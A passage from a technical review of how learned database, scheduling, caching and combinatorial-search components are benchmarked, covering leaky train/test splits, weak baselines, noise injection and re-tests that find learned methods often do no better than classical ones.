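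Large individual errors can also lead an optimiser to choose slow plans even when the model ranks plans well overall. Zero-Shot ranked plans better overall than PostgreSQL, but the plans it chose were slower than PostgreSQL 10's. An optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted running time, so it tends to pick plans whose running time the model has badly underestimated. Similarly, a selection loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep candidates whose scores are too high.

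Heinrich and colleagues trace some of these errors to the training data. The models learn from queries that PostgreSQL has already planned, so their training data contain mostly good plans. About 90% of the table reads in the data were full scans. The rest were index scans, which PostgreSQL had used only where they helped. In a test that varied the share of films a query selected, an index was faster only below about 30%, but four of the seven models chose it every time. Time limits can add to this bias, because if the slowest plans of a certain type never finish, the training data contain only the cases where that type works well.

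The distribution shifts within a single benchmark because the model is trained on the plans PostgreSQL would choose, but in use it has to evaluate all the plans PostgreSQL would reject. Testing on held-out queries does not reveal the problem if PostgreSQL also chose the plans for those queries.

The learned models did better at choosing between join algorithms. One of them, DACE, picked the fastest algorithm for 82% of the IMDb queries, compared with 60% for PostgreSQL 10, though PostgreSQL's choices had the lower total running time. DACE uses PostgreSQL's cost estimate as an input. Without it, DACE's success rate dropped to 44%, and the total running time of its choices rose from 383 to 647 seconds.

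Heinrich and colleagues also replaced the estimated row counts with the true ones. This cut the slowdown of PostgreSQL's join orders relative to the optimum from 16.2% to 1.0% in version 10 and from 24.9% to 0.8% in version 16, while Zero-Shot improved only slightly. On these queries, PostgreSQL's simple cost formula was nearly good enough, and most of the loss came from inaccurate row counts. That suggests a better cardinality estimator would help more than a better cost model. However, Wang and colleagues' accuracy results cover only single tables, and join orders depend on estimates for several tables together.

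*Practical MCTS-based Query Optimization* similarly attributes the instability of two optimisers, AlphaJoin and HyperQO, on varied workloads to their learned cost models. Both optimisers explore join orders by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible choices and concentrates on the promising ones. The search worked well, but the cost models guiding it made severe errors on queries unlike those in training. The paper proposes keeping the search and using the database's own cost model instead.

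### Whole optimisers and the choice of split

*Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2024) tested five complete learned optimisers. Neo and Balsa build whole plans with a neural network that predicts the shortest running time a partial plan can lead to. LEON generates many possible plans and ranks them. Bao and HybridQO leave more of the planning to PostgreSQL. Bao tells it which join and scan methods to avoid. HybridQO suggests part of the join order, lets PostgreSQL complete several plans, and picks one.

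Earlier papers had used different PostgreSQL settings. In Bao's experiments, each operation could use 4 MB of working memory, PostgreSQL's default, although the creators of the Join Order Benchmark (JOB) had suggested 2 GB. Balsa's experiments used 4 GB, but with two methods of reading tables disabled for no stated reason. When Lehmann and colleagues disabled those methods, the running times of 24 of JOB's 113 queries changed significantly. One query ran 5.5 times faster and another 2.4 times slower. A learned optimiser's advantage over PostgreSQL can therefore depend partly on how the optimiser's developers configured PostgreSQL.

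The next problem was how to divide the queries between training and testing. JOB's 113 queries come from only 33 templates. The queries in a template use the same tables and joins and differ only in their filters. For example, one might ask for films made before 2000 and another for films made in 2023. Lehmann and colleagues divided the queries in three ways:

- A leave-one-out split puts one query from each template in the test set and the rest in the training set.
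- A random split ignores the templates and puts 80% of the queries in the training set.
- A base-query split keeps all the queries from a template together, in either the training set or the test set.

A random split leaves near-copies of most test queries in the training set. Template 1, for example, has four queries, 1a to 1d. If 1c lands in the test set, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. Even for a template with only two queries, the chance is about 80%. During training, the optimiser tries out plans for 1a, 1b and 1d, and learns which join order is fast. It can then reuse that order for 1c, which has the same tables and joins. This counts as success on an unseen query, although the optimiser may have learned nothing that would help with a new combination of tables. The shortcut works for some templates and not others, because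 the filters sometimes change which order is best.

On JOB's leave-one-out splits, which Lehmann and colleagues expected to be the easiest, the results were as follows:

| Optimiser | Time for the test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | about 30 seconds | none |
| HybridQO | about 2.5 seconds less than PostgreSQL, plus 1.4 seconds for the model's predictions | about 20 hours |
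| Bao | about the same as PostgreSQL, plus 8.5 seconds of extra planning | about 2 hours |
| Neo | 93 seconds | 20–40 hours |
| Balsa | 134 seconds | 40–85 hours |
| LEON | 58 seconds, plus about 9.6 hours of planning | 110–130 hours |

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that PostgreSQL won almost all experiments, though results depended on the split. HybridQO accounted for most of the exceptions. It was significantly faster than PostgreSQL on one leave-one-out split and one random split of JOB. It also won the leave-one-out test on STACK, a second benchmark built on data from the Stack Exchange websites, but some of its queries timed out on STACK's random split. Bao often matched PostgreSQL on JOB but never on STACK, where its planning took much longer.

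The three kinds of split did not follow the expected order of difficulty. Base-query splits were harder for Bao, which matched PostgreSQL on only one of three, and on one of these splits Neo failed to finish three test queries within the time limit. But HybridQO matched PostgreSQL on all three, and both Neo and Balsa were two to three times faster on the random splits than on the supposedly easier leave-one-out splits. Each split also has different test queries, so the total times are not directly comparable. The experiment shows that the split can change the result, but it does not measure how much of a score comes from near-copies. Researchers could measure this by keeping the test queries the same and training twice, once with other queries from the test queries' templates and once without.

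Equal conditions also put some optimisers at a disadvantage. Bao's developers had trained it on 2,500 generated queries, whereas here it had only the training part of each benchmark. That makes the methods easier to compare, but a company adopting Bao could generate extra queries too. Lehmann and colleagues also limited LEON's training time. They used a version of Neo written by Balsa's developers because Neo's code is not public.

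In a separate test, they trained Bao on a copy of the IMDb data with half the films removed, then ran it on the full data. They updated PostgreSQL's statistics so that Bao received current row estimates, but some queries still ran much slower than when Bao had trained on the full data. One took 8.4 seconds instead of 0.35, and another took 12.2 seconds instead of 2.7. A few queries ran faster, one by a factor of 1.9.

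### Where learned optimisers do beat PostgreSQL

*LQO Evaluation*, a newer study from DARELab at the Athena Research Center, is more favourable to learned optimisers. It compares seven of them with PostgreSQL on eight benchmarks and finds that they can outperform it, especially on data with uneven distributions and strong correlations between columns. On JOB, the learned optimiser LOGER ran up to 2.11 times as fast as PostgreSQL. On TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard business benchmarks, the gap was much narrower, and some learned optimisers struggled to match PostgreSQL.

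This pattern fits the assumptions behind traditional estimators, which do well when values are evenly spread and columns are independent. Both conditions largely hold in the TPC benchmarks, so a learned optimiser has less to improve there. PostgreSQL makes larger errors on skewed and correlated data. A company could check its own data for skew and correlation to judge in advance whether a learned optimiser is worth trying.

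DARELab's results differ from Lehmann and colleagues' partly because the two groups tested different optimisers, though both used PostgreSQL 12.5. Lehmann and colleagues left out LOGER and two others for practical reasons, such as unavailable code or the need to turn off parallel execution. DARELab's code repository, *Learned Optimizers Benchmarking Suite*, contains Balsa, Bao, BASE, FASTgres, Lero, LOGER and Neo, only three of which were in the earlier study. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that learned optimisers in general lose to PostgreSQL, since a different selection included at least one that clearly beat PostgreSQL on the same benchmark.

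Training choices also affected the scores. DARELab found that training on simple queries first reduced running time by 6.6% compared with a random order. Stopping training after a fixed number of rounds often left a model performing worse than it had at other points in training. Neo's running time varied by up to 104 seconds between runs, so a single good run of an optimiser like Neo is weak evidence of how the next one will perform. Bao and FASTgres, which only guide PostgreSQL's own planning, gave much more consistent results.

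DARELab then tested the optimisers on unseen queries, on databases with altered table structures, and on data that had changed over time. Performance often fell sharply. Most of the optimisers had particular trouble with changed data and with combinations of joins not seen in training. Changes to the table structure cause problems for optimisers that give each table a fixed position in a list of inputs, because a new table has no position in that list.

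The developers of learned optimisers knew about this problem from the start. *Neo* (2019) describes a test in which the optimiser trained on JOB and then planned Ext-JOB, a set of entirely new queries. Its performance dropped, though it still matched or beat the databases' own optimisers, and it improved after just five more rounds of training that included the new queries. Lehmann and colleagues object that Ext-JOB adds sorting and grouping, which gives an advantage to optimisers that favour merge joins, because merge joins produce sorted output. A test on new queries can therefore still favour one method if those queries share certain features.

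### Methods designed for changed queries and data

Several groups have since designed components for these conditions. One approach changes how a model trains. In *CardOOD*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) adapt six training methods for cardinality estimators that learn from example queries. Some of the methods sort the training queries into groups, such as by template, and encourage the network to represent the groups similarly, in the hope that what the groups share will also hold for new queries. A method of their own uses the fact that some queries must return at least as many rows as others. For example, a search for films made after 1990 cannot return fewer rows than a search for films made after 2000. Such relations also hold for queries unlike any in training.

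In PostgreSQL, the resulting estimators reduced query running time by up to 5.6% on IMDb queries, 36.6% on the DSB benchmark and 4.6% on JOB-light. These are maximums from a framework with six training methods and two types of network, so a user who had to choose one combination in advance might gain less. Li and colleagues designed these methods to handle changes in the queries, not updates to the data.

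*Robust Plan Evaluation based on Approximate Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes Roq, a system for comparing plans. Roq was trained on 1,000 queries from the CEB benchmark and then chose plans for JOB's 113 queries, which come from entirely different templates. This avoids the near-copies that a random split of JOB would leave between the training and test sets. The paper reports good performance on JOB and attributes it partly to the way Roq represents tables and queries and partly to the larger training set. Re-tests that train on 80% of JOB use far fewer queries, so some of the failures they report may come from too few examples as well as from the method.

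Another approach corrects the plan while the query is running. *LQRS* (2025) describes an optimiser for Spark SQL, a system for querying large data sets, that uses the results of completed steps to revise the rest of the plan, so it depends less on its initial estimates. In one set of tests, LQRS trained on old versions of the IMDb data, from 1950 and 1980, and ran on the full database. In another, it trained on either JOB or Ext-JOB and ran on both. It was faster than both Spark SQL and Lero, another learned optimiser, in every case except after training on Ext-JOB queries with the 1950 data, when it was slightly slower than Spark SQL. However, its performance dropped more than Lero's when the execution environment changed.

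In *NeurBench* (2025), periodic retraining restored learned optimisers' advantage over PostgreSQL when the data changed. The paper also tests a way to avoid retraining. Because different optimisers cope well with different changes in the data, a second model learns which one to use for each query under a given change. This combination held up in three scenarios that the second model had not seen, but all three were simulated changes to benchmark data, and real changes may differ.

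*RELOAD* (2026) concentrates on performance regressions. Combined with Balsa, the method reduced the number of regressions by a factor of up to 2.4 compared with Bao, 2.3 compared with LOGER and 1.8 compared with Balsa alone. On TPC-DS, it matched PostgreSQL's performance, which the other learned optimisers did not reach, but merely matching PostgreSQL gives users with such workloads little reason to switch. The method also worked on Microsoft's SQL Server, where test queries ran up to 3.1 times faster, which is useful evidence that the gain does not depend on PostgreSQL.

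These results answer part of the criticism, since each method passed at least one test on which earlier optimisers had done poorly. But each method's developers chose its tests, and none of the methods has yet been independently re-tested, as in the work of Lehmann and colleagues or DARELab.

### Weak baselines and easy instances in local search

Learned heuristics for combinatorial problems have been re-tested in a similar way. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Local search starts with some division and improves it by moving one vertex at a time, but it easily gets stuck at a division that no single move can improve. Tabu search, a method from around 1990, deals with this by making the best available move, even if it worsens the division, and forbidding its reversal for a fixed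 number of steps.

In *Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics*, Nath and Kuhnle (2023) re-examined two well-known learned methods. The first, S2V-DQN, had beaten several baselines in its original paper, but the strongest of them was a greedy method already known to be poor at Max-Cut. Nath and Kuhnle compared S2V-DQN with a slightly different greedy method that starts from a random division of the graph and repeatedly makes the best move until no move helps. This method has no settings to tune, but it beat S2V-DQN on nine of ten groups of small graphs. Later methods' wins over S2V-DQN may therefore be weak evidence that they perform well.

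The second method, ECO-DQN, uses a neural network that takes seven facts about each vertex as input. Two of these, how much moving the vertex would improve the result and how long ago it last moved, are the information tabu search uses. The original paper did not compare ECO-DQN with tabu search, so it was unclear how much the network contributed. To find out, Nath and Kuhnle built SoftTabu, which replaces the network with linear regression and uses only those two facts.

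ECO-DQN, SoftTabu and ordinary tabu search all found the best known solution, or came within about 2% of it, on every group of small graphs. They also did about equally well on small graphs of a type they had not trained on. The original evidence that ECO-DQN transfers to new types of graph was therefore correct but uninformative, because the graphs were so easy that a simple heuristic transferred just as well.

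Results differed on GSET, a harder public collection. The two learned methods had been trained on random graphs with 200 vertices, in which every pair of vertices is equally likely to be connected. The table gives the average solution value as a fraction of the best known value.

| Type of graph | Vertices | Tabu search | ECO-DQN | SoftTabu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in training | 800 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
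| Random, as in training | 2,000 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Toroidal (a grid that wraps around) | 800 | 0.951 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Toroidal (a grid that wraps around) | 2,000 | 0.915 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Skew (uneven connectivity) | 800 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.973 |
| Skew (uneven connectivity) | 2,000 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.965 |

ECO-DQN led only on the type of graph it had trained on, by a small margin. On large skew graphs it was well behind both alternatives. Nath and Kuhnle found that it kept moving the same few vertices back and forth instead of exploring. Training it on small skew graphs raised its score on the large ones from 0.864 to 0.945, still below the 0.965 that SoftTabu reached without training on any skew graphs. All the methods had the same number of moves, which if anything favours ECO-DQN, since running a neural network for each move takes longer than evaluating a linear formula.

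Tabu search also has a setting, the number of steps for which it forbids reversing a move, and its scores seem to depend on the graphs used for tuning. When Nath and Kuhnle repeated the experiment with skew graphs for training, tabu search scored 0.978 on the large random graphs instead of 0.953, only slightly below ECO-DQN's original 0.981. A classical baseline can therefore be weak because it was poorly tuned, and its best setting may come from tuning on a different kind of instance from those it is tested on.

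Nath and Kuhnle also tested SoftTabu on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a formula is true. SoftTabu solved 96% of random formulas with 50 variables, compared with 84% for GNNSAT, a local search guided by a neural network, and usually needed fewer steps. This evidence is weaker because the GNNSAT figures come from its original paper, while Nath and Kuhnle generated new formulas for SoftTabu.

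### What public benchmarks leave open

A re-test can correct an unfair baseline or a leaky split, but it usually reuses the public benchmarks on which researchers developed the components. Lehmann and colleagues, for example, chose JOB and STACK partly because most learned optimisers already used one or both. Even if a new split keeps the test queries out of training, the developers may have chosen the network, its inputs and its training settings after seeing results on all 113 JOB queries. The sampling margin for a finished component requires that nobody used the test cases to design that component, so the margin does not strictly apply to these scores.

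The studies are also not fully independent, because JOB, JOB-light and Ext-JOB all use the same IMDb data. Much of the evidence about learned optimisers therefore comes from a single film database. Strong correlations in that database may be why learned optimisers do comparatively well on it, and a company's data may have stronger or weaker correlations.

Most of the evidence also comes from PostgreSQL. Moving Balsa to another database, DuckDB, was a research project in itself for Hong and Marcus (*Can Learned Query Optimizers Adapt Across DBMS Architectures?*, 2026). DuckDB cannot impose a chosen plan or set a time limit for a single query, and Balsa's training relies on both, so they had to build substitutes first.

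Public benchmarks also provide little information about how often users run each query. Lehmann and colleagues add up the time for all test queries, counting each one once, but a company may run one query thousands of times an hour and another once a month. If a learned optimiser speeds up the monthly query by a minute but adds 50 milliseconds of planning to the frequent one, the benchmark total improves, yet within a day the added planning takes more time than the optimiser saves. DARELab tested a wider range of queries by including SQLStorm, a benchmark of complex queries written by a language model, but only the company's own query logs record how often each query runs.

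## Experiments that inject noise

Developers with only one benchmark can still learn something about other workloads by altering the cases they have. Noise injection means deliberately adding random changes to a component's inputs, training labels or outputs. Researchers use it in three ways:

- They add noise during training, in the hope that the model will depend less on accidental details of its training cases.
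- They add errors to a finished model's predictions, to find out how accurate the predictions need to be.
- They replace the model's output with random values, to find out how much of the system's score depends on the model.

### Why noisy inputs make a model less sensitive

Suppose training minimises the squared difference between a model's output f(x) and the correct value y. At each training step, the developer adds a small random vector ε to the input x. Its entries are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance σ². For small noise, the output is approximately

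f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x) + ½ εᵀHε

The gradient ∇f lists how steeply the output changes with each input, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how those slopes themselves change. Subtracting y, squaring, and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in σ²,

average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr H

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The term ε·∇f(x) averages to zero, but its square averages to σ²‖∇f(x)‖². When the model already fits well, its errors around any given input are about as often positive as negative, so the last term roughly cancels over the training set. That leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty of σ²‖∇f‖² on sensitivity to the inputs. Christopher Bishop published this result in 1995. For a linear model H is zero, and the formula is exact.

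The penalty can help on new workloads. Suppose a cost model takes two inputs, a and b, which always equal each other and the correct answer in the training data. The formulas 10a − 9b and (a + b)/2 both fit that data perfectly. Their squared gradients are 10² + 9² = 181 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so with σ = 0.1 the penalties are 1.81 and 0.005, and training with noise strongly favours (a + b)/2. On a new workload where a is 5 and b is 6, (a + b)/2 gives 5.5, while 10a − 9b gives −4.

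Training with input noise also penalizes sensitivity that the model needs. If the correct answer is 3x, and x has mean 0 and variance 1, training with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 produces a slope of 3/1.25 = 2.4. The model's response to x is then a fifth too small, even on cases from the benchmark it was tuned on.

Adding small noise to a model's inputs prepares it only for cases close to those it trained on. In Stephenson and colleagues' prefetching experiment, a couple of the newer programs benefited from aggressive prefetching. Slightly changing the measured features of the older programs would not have produced a program like that. To prepare a model for a change that large, the noise has to imitate it.

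### Hiding parts of a query

A cardinality estimator that learns from past queries can fail when users start querying tables or columns that were absent from those queries. In *Robust Query Driven Cardinality Estimation under Changing Workloads*, Negi, Wu and colleagues (2023) imitate this situation during training with query masking, which hides randomly chosen table or column features from the network. The network then has to estimate the row count from the remaining inputs, which include PostgreSQL's own estimates. When a query filters on an unfamiliar column, PostgreSQL's estimate still reflects the filter, so a network that has learned to use that estimate has some information about the new query.

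One study trained an estimator on generated queries of at most three tables and tested it on the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), whose queries join up to 16. Queries ran twice as fast as with PostgreSQL's own estimates. The test queries came from a different source than the training queries, so the gain extends beyond the training suite, although both sets use the same film database. The speedup was measured for the complete method, which changes how the network represents a query in addition to injecting noise.

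A smaller experiment isolates the effect of masking by comparing two networks with the same inputs and the same training queries, all from one template, where only one network trained with masking. On new queries from that template, the network trained without masking beat PostgreSQL. On a template it had not seen, its results over three training runs ranged from about as good as PostgreSQL to many times worse. The network trained with masking did consistently well on both templates. In other tests with larger changes, the new methods were hardly better than PostgreSQL, but Negi and colleagues report that these methods were never worse, while standard estimators of this type could be much worse.

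Masking probably works by making the network depend more on statistics about the data and less on which tables and columns appeared in past queries. That would fit Li and colleagues' observation that estimators that model the data, instead of learning from queries, are robust to different query workloads.

Masking may be less useful for estimators that have no samples or histograms to fall back on. *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) studies estimators in this position because they have no access to the data. In the production workloads it describes, users often reuse query templates but change the filter values. For queries collected at ByteDance, the logs recorded only the final row count and not the counts for parts of the query, which leaves less to learn from. The paper's system, GRASP, gets its robustness from the model's structure. One part estimates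 the effect of range filters on each table in a way that tolerates changed values, and another learns a compact summary of how the tables join.

### Randomised network conditions

Video players choose a picture quality for each stretch of video, and congestion-control algorithms decide how fast to send data over a network. Both must work over connections that differ greatly. Developers can train a learned controller on simulated networks, drawing the bandwidth, delay and other settings at random for each run. This varies the whole situation rather than making small changes to individual numbers, so the formula for small Gaussian noise does not describe its effect.

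When training conditions are drawn purely at random, much of the training time goes to conditions where the controller has little left to learn. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) describes Genet, a training method that searches for conditions where the controller does much worse than a hand-written, rule-based baseline and trains more on those. This should in particular reduce regressions, where replacing the rule with the learned controller makes performance worse.

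The paper reports better performance and generalisation for three kinds of controller across various environments and workloads. Its conclusion does not distinguish between new samples from the training ranges and conditions outside those ranges, and only the latter would test out-of-suite performance. Genet also cannot find weaknesses under conditions its simulator never produces, which matters when a controller moves from emulated networks to live video streaming.

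### Noisy labels and leaked answers

Noise in the training labels, unlike noise in the inputs, does not penalize the model's sensitivity to its inputs. If the developer adds a random error ν with mean 0 to the correct value y, the average squared loss becomes (f(x) − y)² + Var(ν), and the added term does not depend on the model. The noise makes the labels less reliable, so training needs more of them to reach the same accuracy.

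Compiler researchers therefore try to remove label noise. In *Compilation Forking*, Mosaner, Leopoldseder and colleagues (2022) collected training data for loop optimisations in GraalVM, a compiler that works while the program runs. It may compile the same function differently each time, and the function's running time also depends on how the program calls it. The researchers copied a half-compiled function, applied a different option to each copy, and ran the copies in turn within a single program run. They cite earlier work that found that measuring a difference of about 10% takes at least 1,000 calls.

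Models trained on the cleaner data matched GraalVM's highly tuned heuristics on average over each benchmark suite. Individual benchmarks ranged from 20% faster to 17% slower, so better labels were evidently not enough to prevent regressions.

A large network can fit random labels almost as easily as correct ones. In *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) tested this on six types of network that perform tasks such as naming a Java method or finding a wrongly used variable. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training examples and usually tested the networks on clean data.

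When method names in the training data were replaced with random wrong ones, the network Code2Vec scored nearly as well on the corrupted data as on the original. It had about 62.5 million adjustable parameters on the smallest data set, which has 10,000 methods. Code2Seq, with 3.8 million, could not fully fit the random names. Most of the networks did worse on clean test data as the noise increased, but Code2Vec's test score fell only slightly. The gap between training and test scores followed no regular pattern, so a developer could not have used it to tell how noisy the labels were.

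The experiments compared training on the original labels with training on deliberately corrupted ones. If the training score hardly changes, the network has enough capacity to memorise its training cases, so a high training score is no evidence that it has found a general rule. Training on random labels is a practical way to check the capacity of a large network, which the pseudo-dimension measures in theory.

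In another experiment, Rabin and colleagues changed the inputs in ways that revealed the answers. In examples with a wrongly used variable, they replaced that variable with the word "BUGGY" and marked the correct one. In examples without an error, they inserted a different marker. With markers in every training example, the networks reached almost perfect training scores nearly at once, but did little better than chance on held-out code without markers. A benchmark could mislead developers in the same way if its cases accidentally contained a clue to the right answer. Held-out cases from the same benchmark would contain the clue too, so testing on them would not expose the problem.

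Deleting a random statement from each method resembles query masking, but it made almost no difference to the test scores. The likely reason is that these networks use only a few words of the code, so the remaining statements usually contain enough information. The test methods were also complete, whereas the queries in Negi and colleagues' tests had the kind of unfamiliar feature that masking imitates. Hiding inputs during training probably helps only if similar information is missing or unreliable in use.

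The evidence that training with noise helps on other benchmark suites is therefore strongest for cardinality estimation. None of these studies trained a component for a compiler, cache or job scheduler with added noise and then tested it on a different suite, so their results apply to those systems only by analogy.

### Wrong predictions in a working scheduler

A developer can also alter the model's predictions without changing the model. *AugServe* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a scheduler for servers that run large language models. Each request takes up graphics memory while the server writes the answer, and some requests pause to wait for an external tool, such as a web service. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a few long or paused requests can hold up many short ones.

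AugServe uses a small neural network to predict how long each answer will be and how long the tool will take. From these predictions it estimates how much memory the request will occupy and for how long. Its priority formula is

priority = (1 + β × waiting time) / (memory use added up over time)

where β sets how much weight waiting receives. Requests that need little memory go first, but any request moves up as it waits. When a tool returns its result, AugServe replaces the predictions for the completed step with what actually happened and calculates a new priority.

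Wang, Jin and colleagues tested the effect of wrong predictions by multiplying each prediction by either 1 + p or 1 − p, chosen at random, with p between 10% and 50%. These errors were added to those of the network, which predicted the right range for the answer's length only 65% of the time on this data set.

Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet limits on both the wait for the first word and the total time relative to the answer's length. It stayed largely stable at every error level, as did average time relative to length. The average wait for the first word rose by roughly 10 to 20 seconds at errors of 40–50%.

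Wang, Jin and colleagues call this increase mild, but a request counts towards goodput only if its first word arrives within one second. In a separate test with the same model and hardware, requests arrived at three per second and only 1.07 per second met both limits, so nearly two thirds were already too slow without added errors. Delaying those requests further does not reduce goodput, so some users may wait much longer while the main score stays the same.

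The AugServe paper attributes the stability to the corrections the system makes when a tool returns. The form of the noise probably also contributed. If priority depended on a single prediction, errors of 50% could reverse the order of two requests only if the larger prediction was less than three times the smaller. Even then, the smaller prediction would have to go up and the larger go down, which happens a quarter of the time. A request with a predicted length of 100 words would always stay ahead of one with 1,000, because the first prediction could rise to at most 150 and the second could fall to no less than 500.

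### Why errors in real use add up

Independent errors also partly cancel. Suppose 100 paused requests each have a predicted tool time of 10 seconds, and each prediction is off by 50% in a random direction. The error in the total is typically about 50 seconds out of 1,000, or 5%, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. But if every prediction is 50% too low, the total is 50% too low.

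A distribution shift usually produces errors that share a cause. If one web service becomes slow, AugServe's network will underestimate how long every request that uses it will take. Those requests will all receive too high a priority at the same time, and together they can occupy memory that other requests need. A test with independent errors of the same average size would not reproduce this effect.

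A poorly trained predictor makes more realistic mistakes than a random number generator. In *Robust Learning-Augmented Caching*, Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues (2021) tested such a predictor on recorded memory requests from 13 programs in the SPEC CPU2006 suite. For each program, they trained a neural network called Parrot to predict which item the best possible policy would evict, and when each item would be requested again. They also trained a weaker version on only the first 1% of the training data, and tested both on the last 10% of the program's recording.

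With full training, the version that predicted evictions did much better on some programs than the usual rule of evicting the least recently used item. On sphinx3, a speech recognition program, it found the requested item in the cache 70.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the usual rule and 74.8% for the best possible policy. With 1% of the data, the predictors clearly beat Marker on only four programs. On two others, bzip and xalanc, their excess misses over the best possible policy were more than twice those of the usual rule.

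Chłędowski and colleagues tested several algorithms that combine such predictions with a worst-case guarantee. The two simplest performed best. They follow either the predictor or Marker, count the misses each would have had, and switch when the one they are following is doing much worse. With the fully trained predictor, these algorithms followed it more than 97% of the time and lost little of its benefit. With the weak predictor, they did about as well as the better of the predictor and Marker.

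The more elaborate algorithms, including Predictive Marker, were no more robust and only slightly outperformed Marker even when the predictor was excellent. A version of the switching method that chooses at random has a better theoretical guarantee but did worse in these tests because it took longer to settle on the better option. Chłędowski and colleagues conclude that the theoretical ratios are a poor guide to which algorithm works best in practice.

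The experiment shows that switching protects against a predictor with too little training and adds little overhead. Each predictor ran on the same program it was trained on, so this is not an out-of-suite test.

### One changed request

Coester, Tudose and Turoczy (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions*, prove that changing a single request can remove the entire benefit that the BlindOracle algorithm gets from otherwise perfect predictions. BlindOracle is one of the two simple algorithms that did best in the 2021 experiments. On a cache miss, it evicts the page it predicts will go longest before its next request, and it switches to a standard algorithm if that algorithm would have had fewer misses overall.

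Suppose a cache holds three pages. The predictor forecasts requests for pages 1, 2, 3 and then 1 again, but the fourth request is for page 2. The program then requests pages 2, 3 and 4 in turn, repeatedly. These three pages would fit in the cache, but the algorithm never evicts page 1, because its predicted next request, at step 4, is earlier than that of any other page. Page 1 is never requested again, so the other three pages have to share two places, and half of the requests miss.

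The standard algorithm drops page 1 and soon has no misses, so BlindOracle switches to it, which is the right decision at that point. On the final part of the sequence, the standard algorithm does as badly as it ever can compared with the best possible policy. The predictions for this part are correct, but following them earlier caused so many misses that BlindOracle does not return to them. Because of the changed request, BlindOracle does no better overall than an algorithm without predictions, but its worst-case guarantee still holds.

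The contrast with AugServe depends on how each system detects a wrong prediction. AugServe receives the actual duration when a tool call returns. In the caching example, the wrong prediction for page 1 would be replaced only if the page were requested again, which never happens. Multiplying correct predictions by 0.5 or 1.5 would not uncover this weakness, because each page would still eventually be requested again and get a new prediction.

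An engineer could handle this sequence by ignoring predictions whose time has passed, but it illustrates a general gap in guarantees that depend on prediction error. Coester and colleagues distinguish smoothness, where a small prediction error causes little loss, from stability, where a small change in the requests causes only a small prediction error. Predicted request times allow smoothness but lack stability, because a single change can postpone a request indefinitely.

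Predicting the best action has a similar weakness. In one example, the choice is effectively between single tickets at 1 each and a pass at 9.5. The pass is cheaper for ten trips, but single tickets are cheaper for nine, so cancelling one of ten trips changes every purchase.

Coester and colleagues propose predicting a set of prices instead. In the ticket example, each trip gets a price, and the prices of the trips an option covers can't total more than the option costs. The best prices show how much each trip contributes to the lowest possible total cost, and they change only a little when one trip is added or removed. The researchers prove that algorithms can use such predictions for two broad classes of problem, one of which includes caching. But they also show that for a more general covering problem, even perfect prices may not help at all.

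### Random values in place of the model

An experiment can also replace the model completely with noise. *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther, Kißig and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to a solver that Li, Chen and Koltun published in 2018. The solver looks for a maximum independent set, the largest group of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge.

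A neural network gives each vertex a probability of belonging to the group. The solver goes through the vertices from most to least probable, adding each one and ruling out its neighbours, until it reaches a vertex it has already ruled out. It saves this partial solution and later reruns the network on the remaining vertices. Each run produces 32 different sets of probabilities, so the search branches into many partial solutions.

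The solver also uses two hand-built methods from KaMIS, a conventional solver for the same problem. The first is a set of reduction rules that shrink the graph without losing the best answer. For example, a vertex with only one neighbour can always join the group, so the solver can add it and remove both vertices from the graph. The second is local search, which improves the finished solution.

Böther and colleagues rewrote the solver and replaced the network's probabilities with random numbers. The table shows the average size of the groups the solver found, where larger is better.

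| Graphs | Network alone | Network with reduction and local search | Random values with reduction and local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random graphs, 50–100 vertices | 19.88 | 20.83 | 20.83 |
| Large hyperbolic random graphs, 700–800 vertices | 221.80 (solved 5 of 100) | 304.21 | 304.21 |
| SATLIB, graphs made from logic formulas | 340.50 (solved 2 of 500) | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| VC-BM, graphs designed to be hard | 37.20 | 44.35 | 44.58 |
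| DIMACS challenge graphs | 57.68 | 76.49 | 76.51 |

With the hand-built methods switched on, random values did as well as the network on every collection and very slightly better on the last three. The comparison in the table is not fully controlled, because the version with random values also used two improvements to the search. One of them, a change to which partial solution the solver continues with, raised the number of large hyperbolic graphs solved without reduction from 5 to 98 out of 100. But Böther and colleagues report that the network and random values gave practically identical results whenever reduction and local search were on.

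Random values also saved time, since they need no graphics processor. On SATLIB, the randomised version took 5.6 seconds on average to reach its best solution, compared with 9.6 for the version with the network.

With the hand-built methods off, using random values instead of the network gave slightly worse solutions on small random graphs and no solutions for most of the larger ones. On graphs from the website Reddit, however, random values did better than the network, so what it had learned from its SATLIB training graphs hurt its performance there.

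The network also performed poorly on its own collection. Without reduction and local search, the original code found no solutions for the SATLIB test graphs, although the 2018 paper reported an average solution size of 426. Böther and colleagues tried both the published network and one they trained themselves, and contacted the original developers without success.

The hand-built methods explain most of the good results. On several types of random graph, reduction alone reached the best known solution. On VC-BM, reduction did not help, so the improvement presumably came from local search. KaMIS, which uses the same methods without a network, solved almost all the graphs perfectly and was usually faster than the learned solver.

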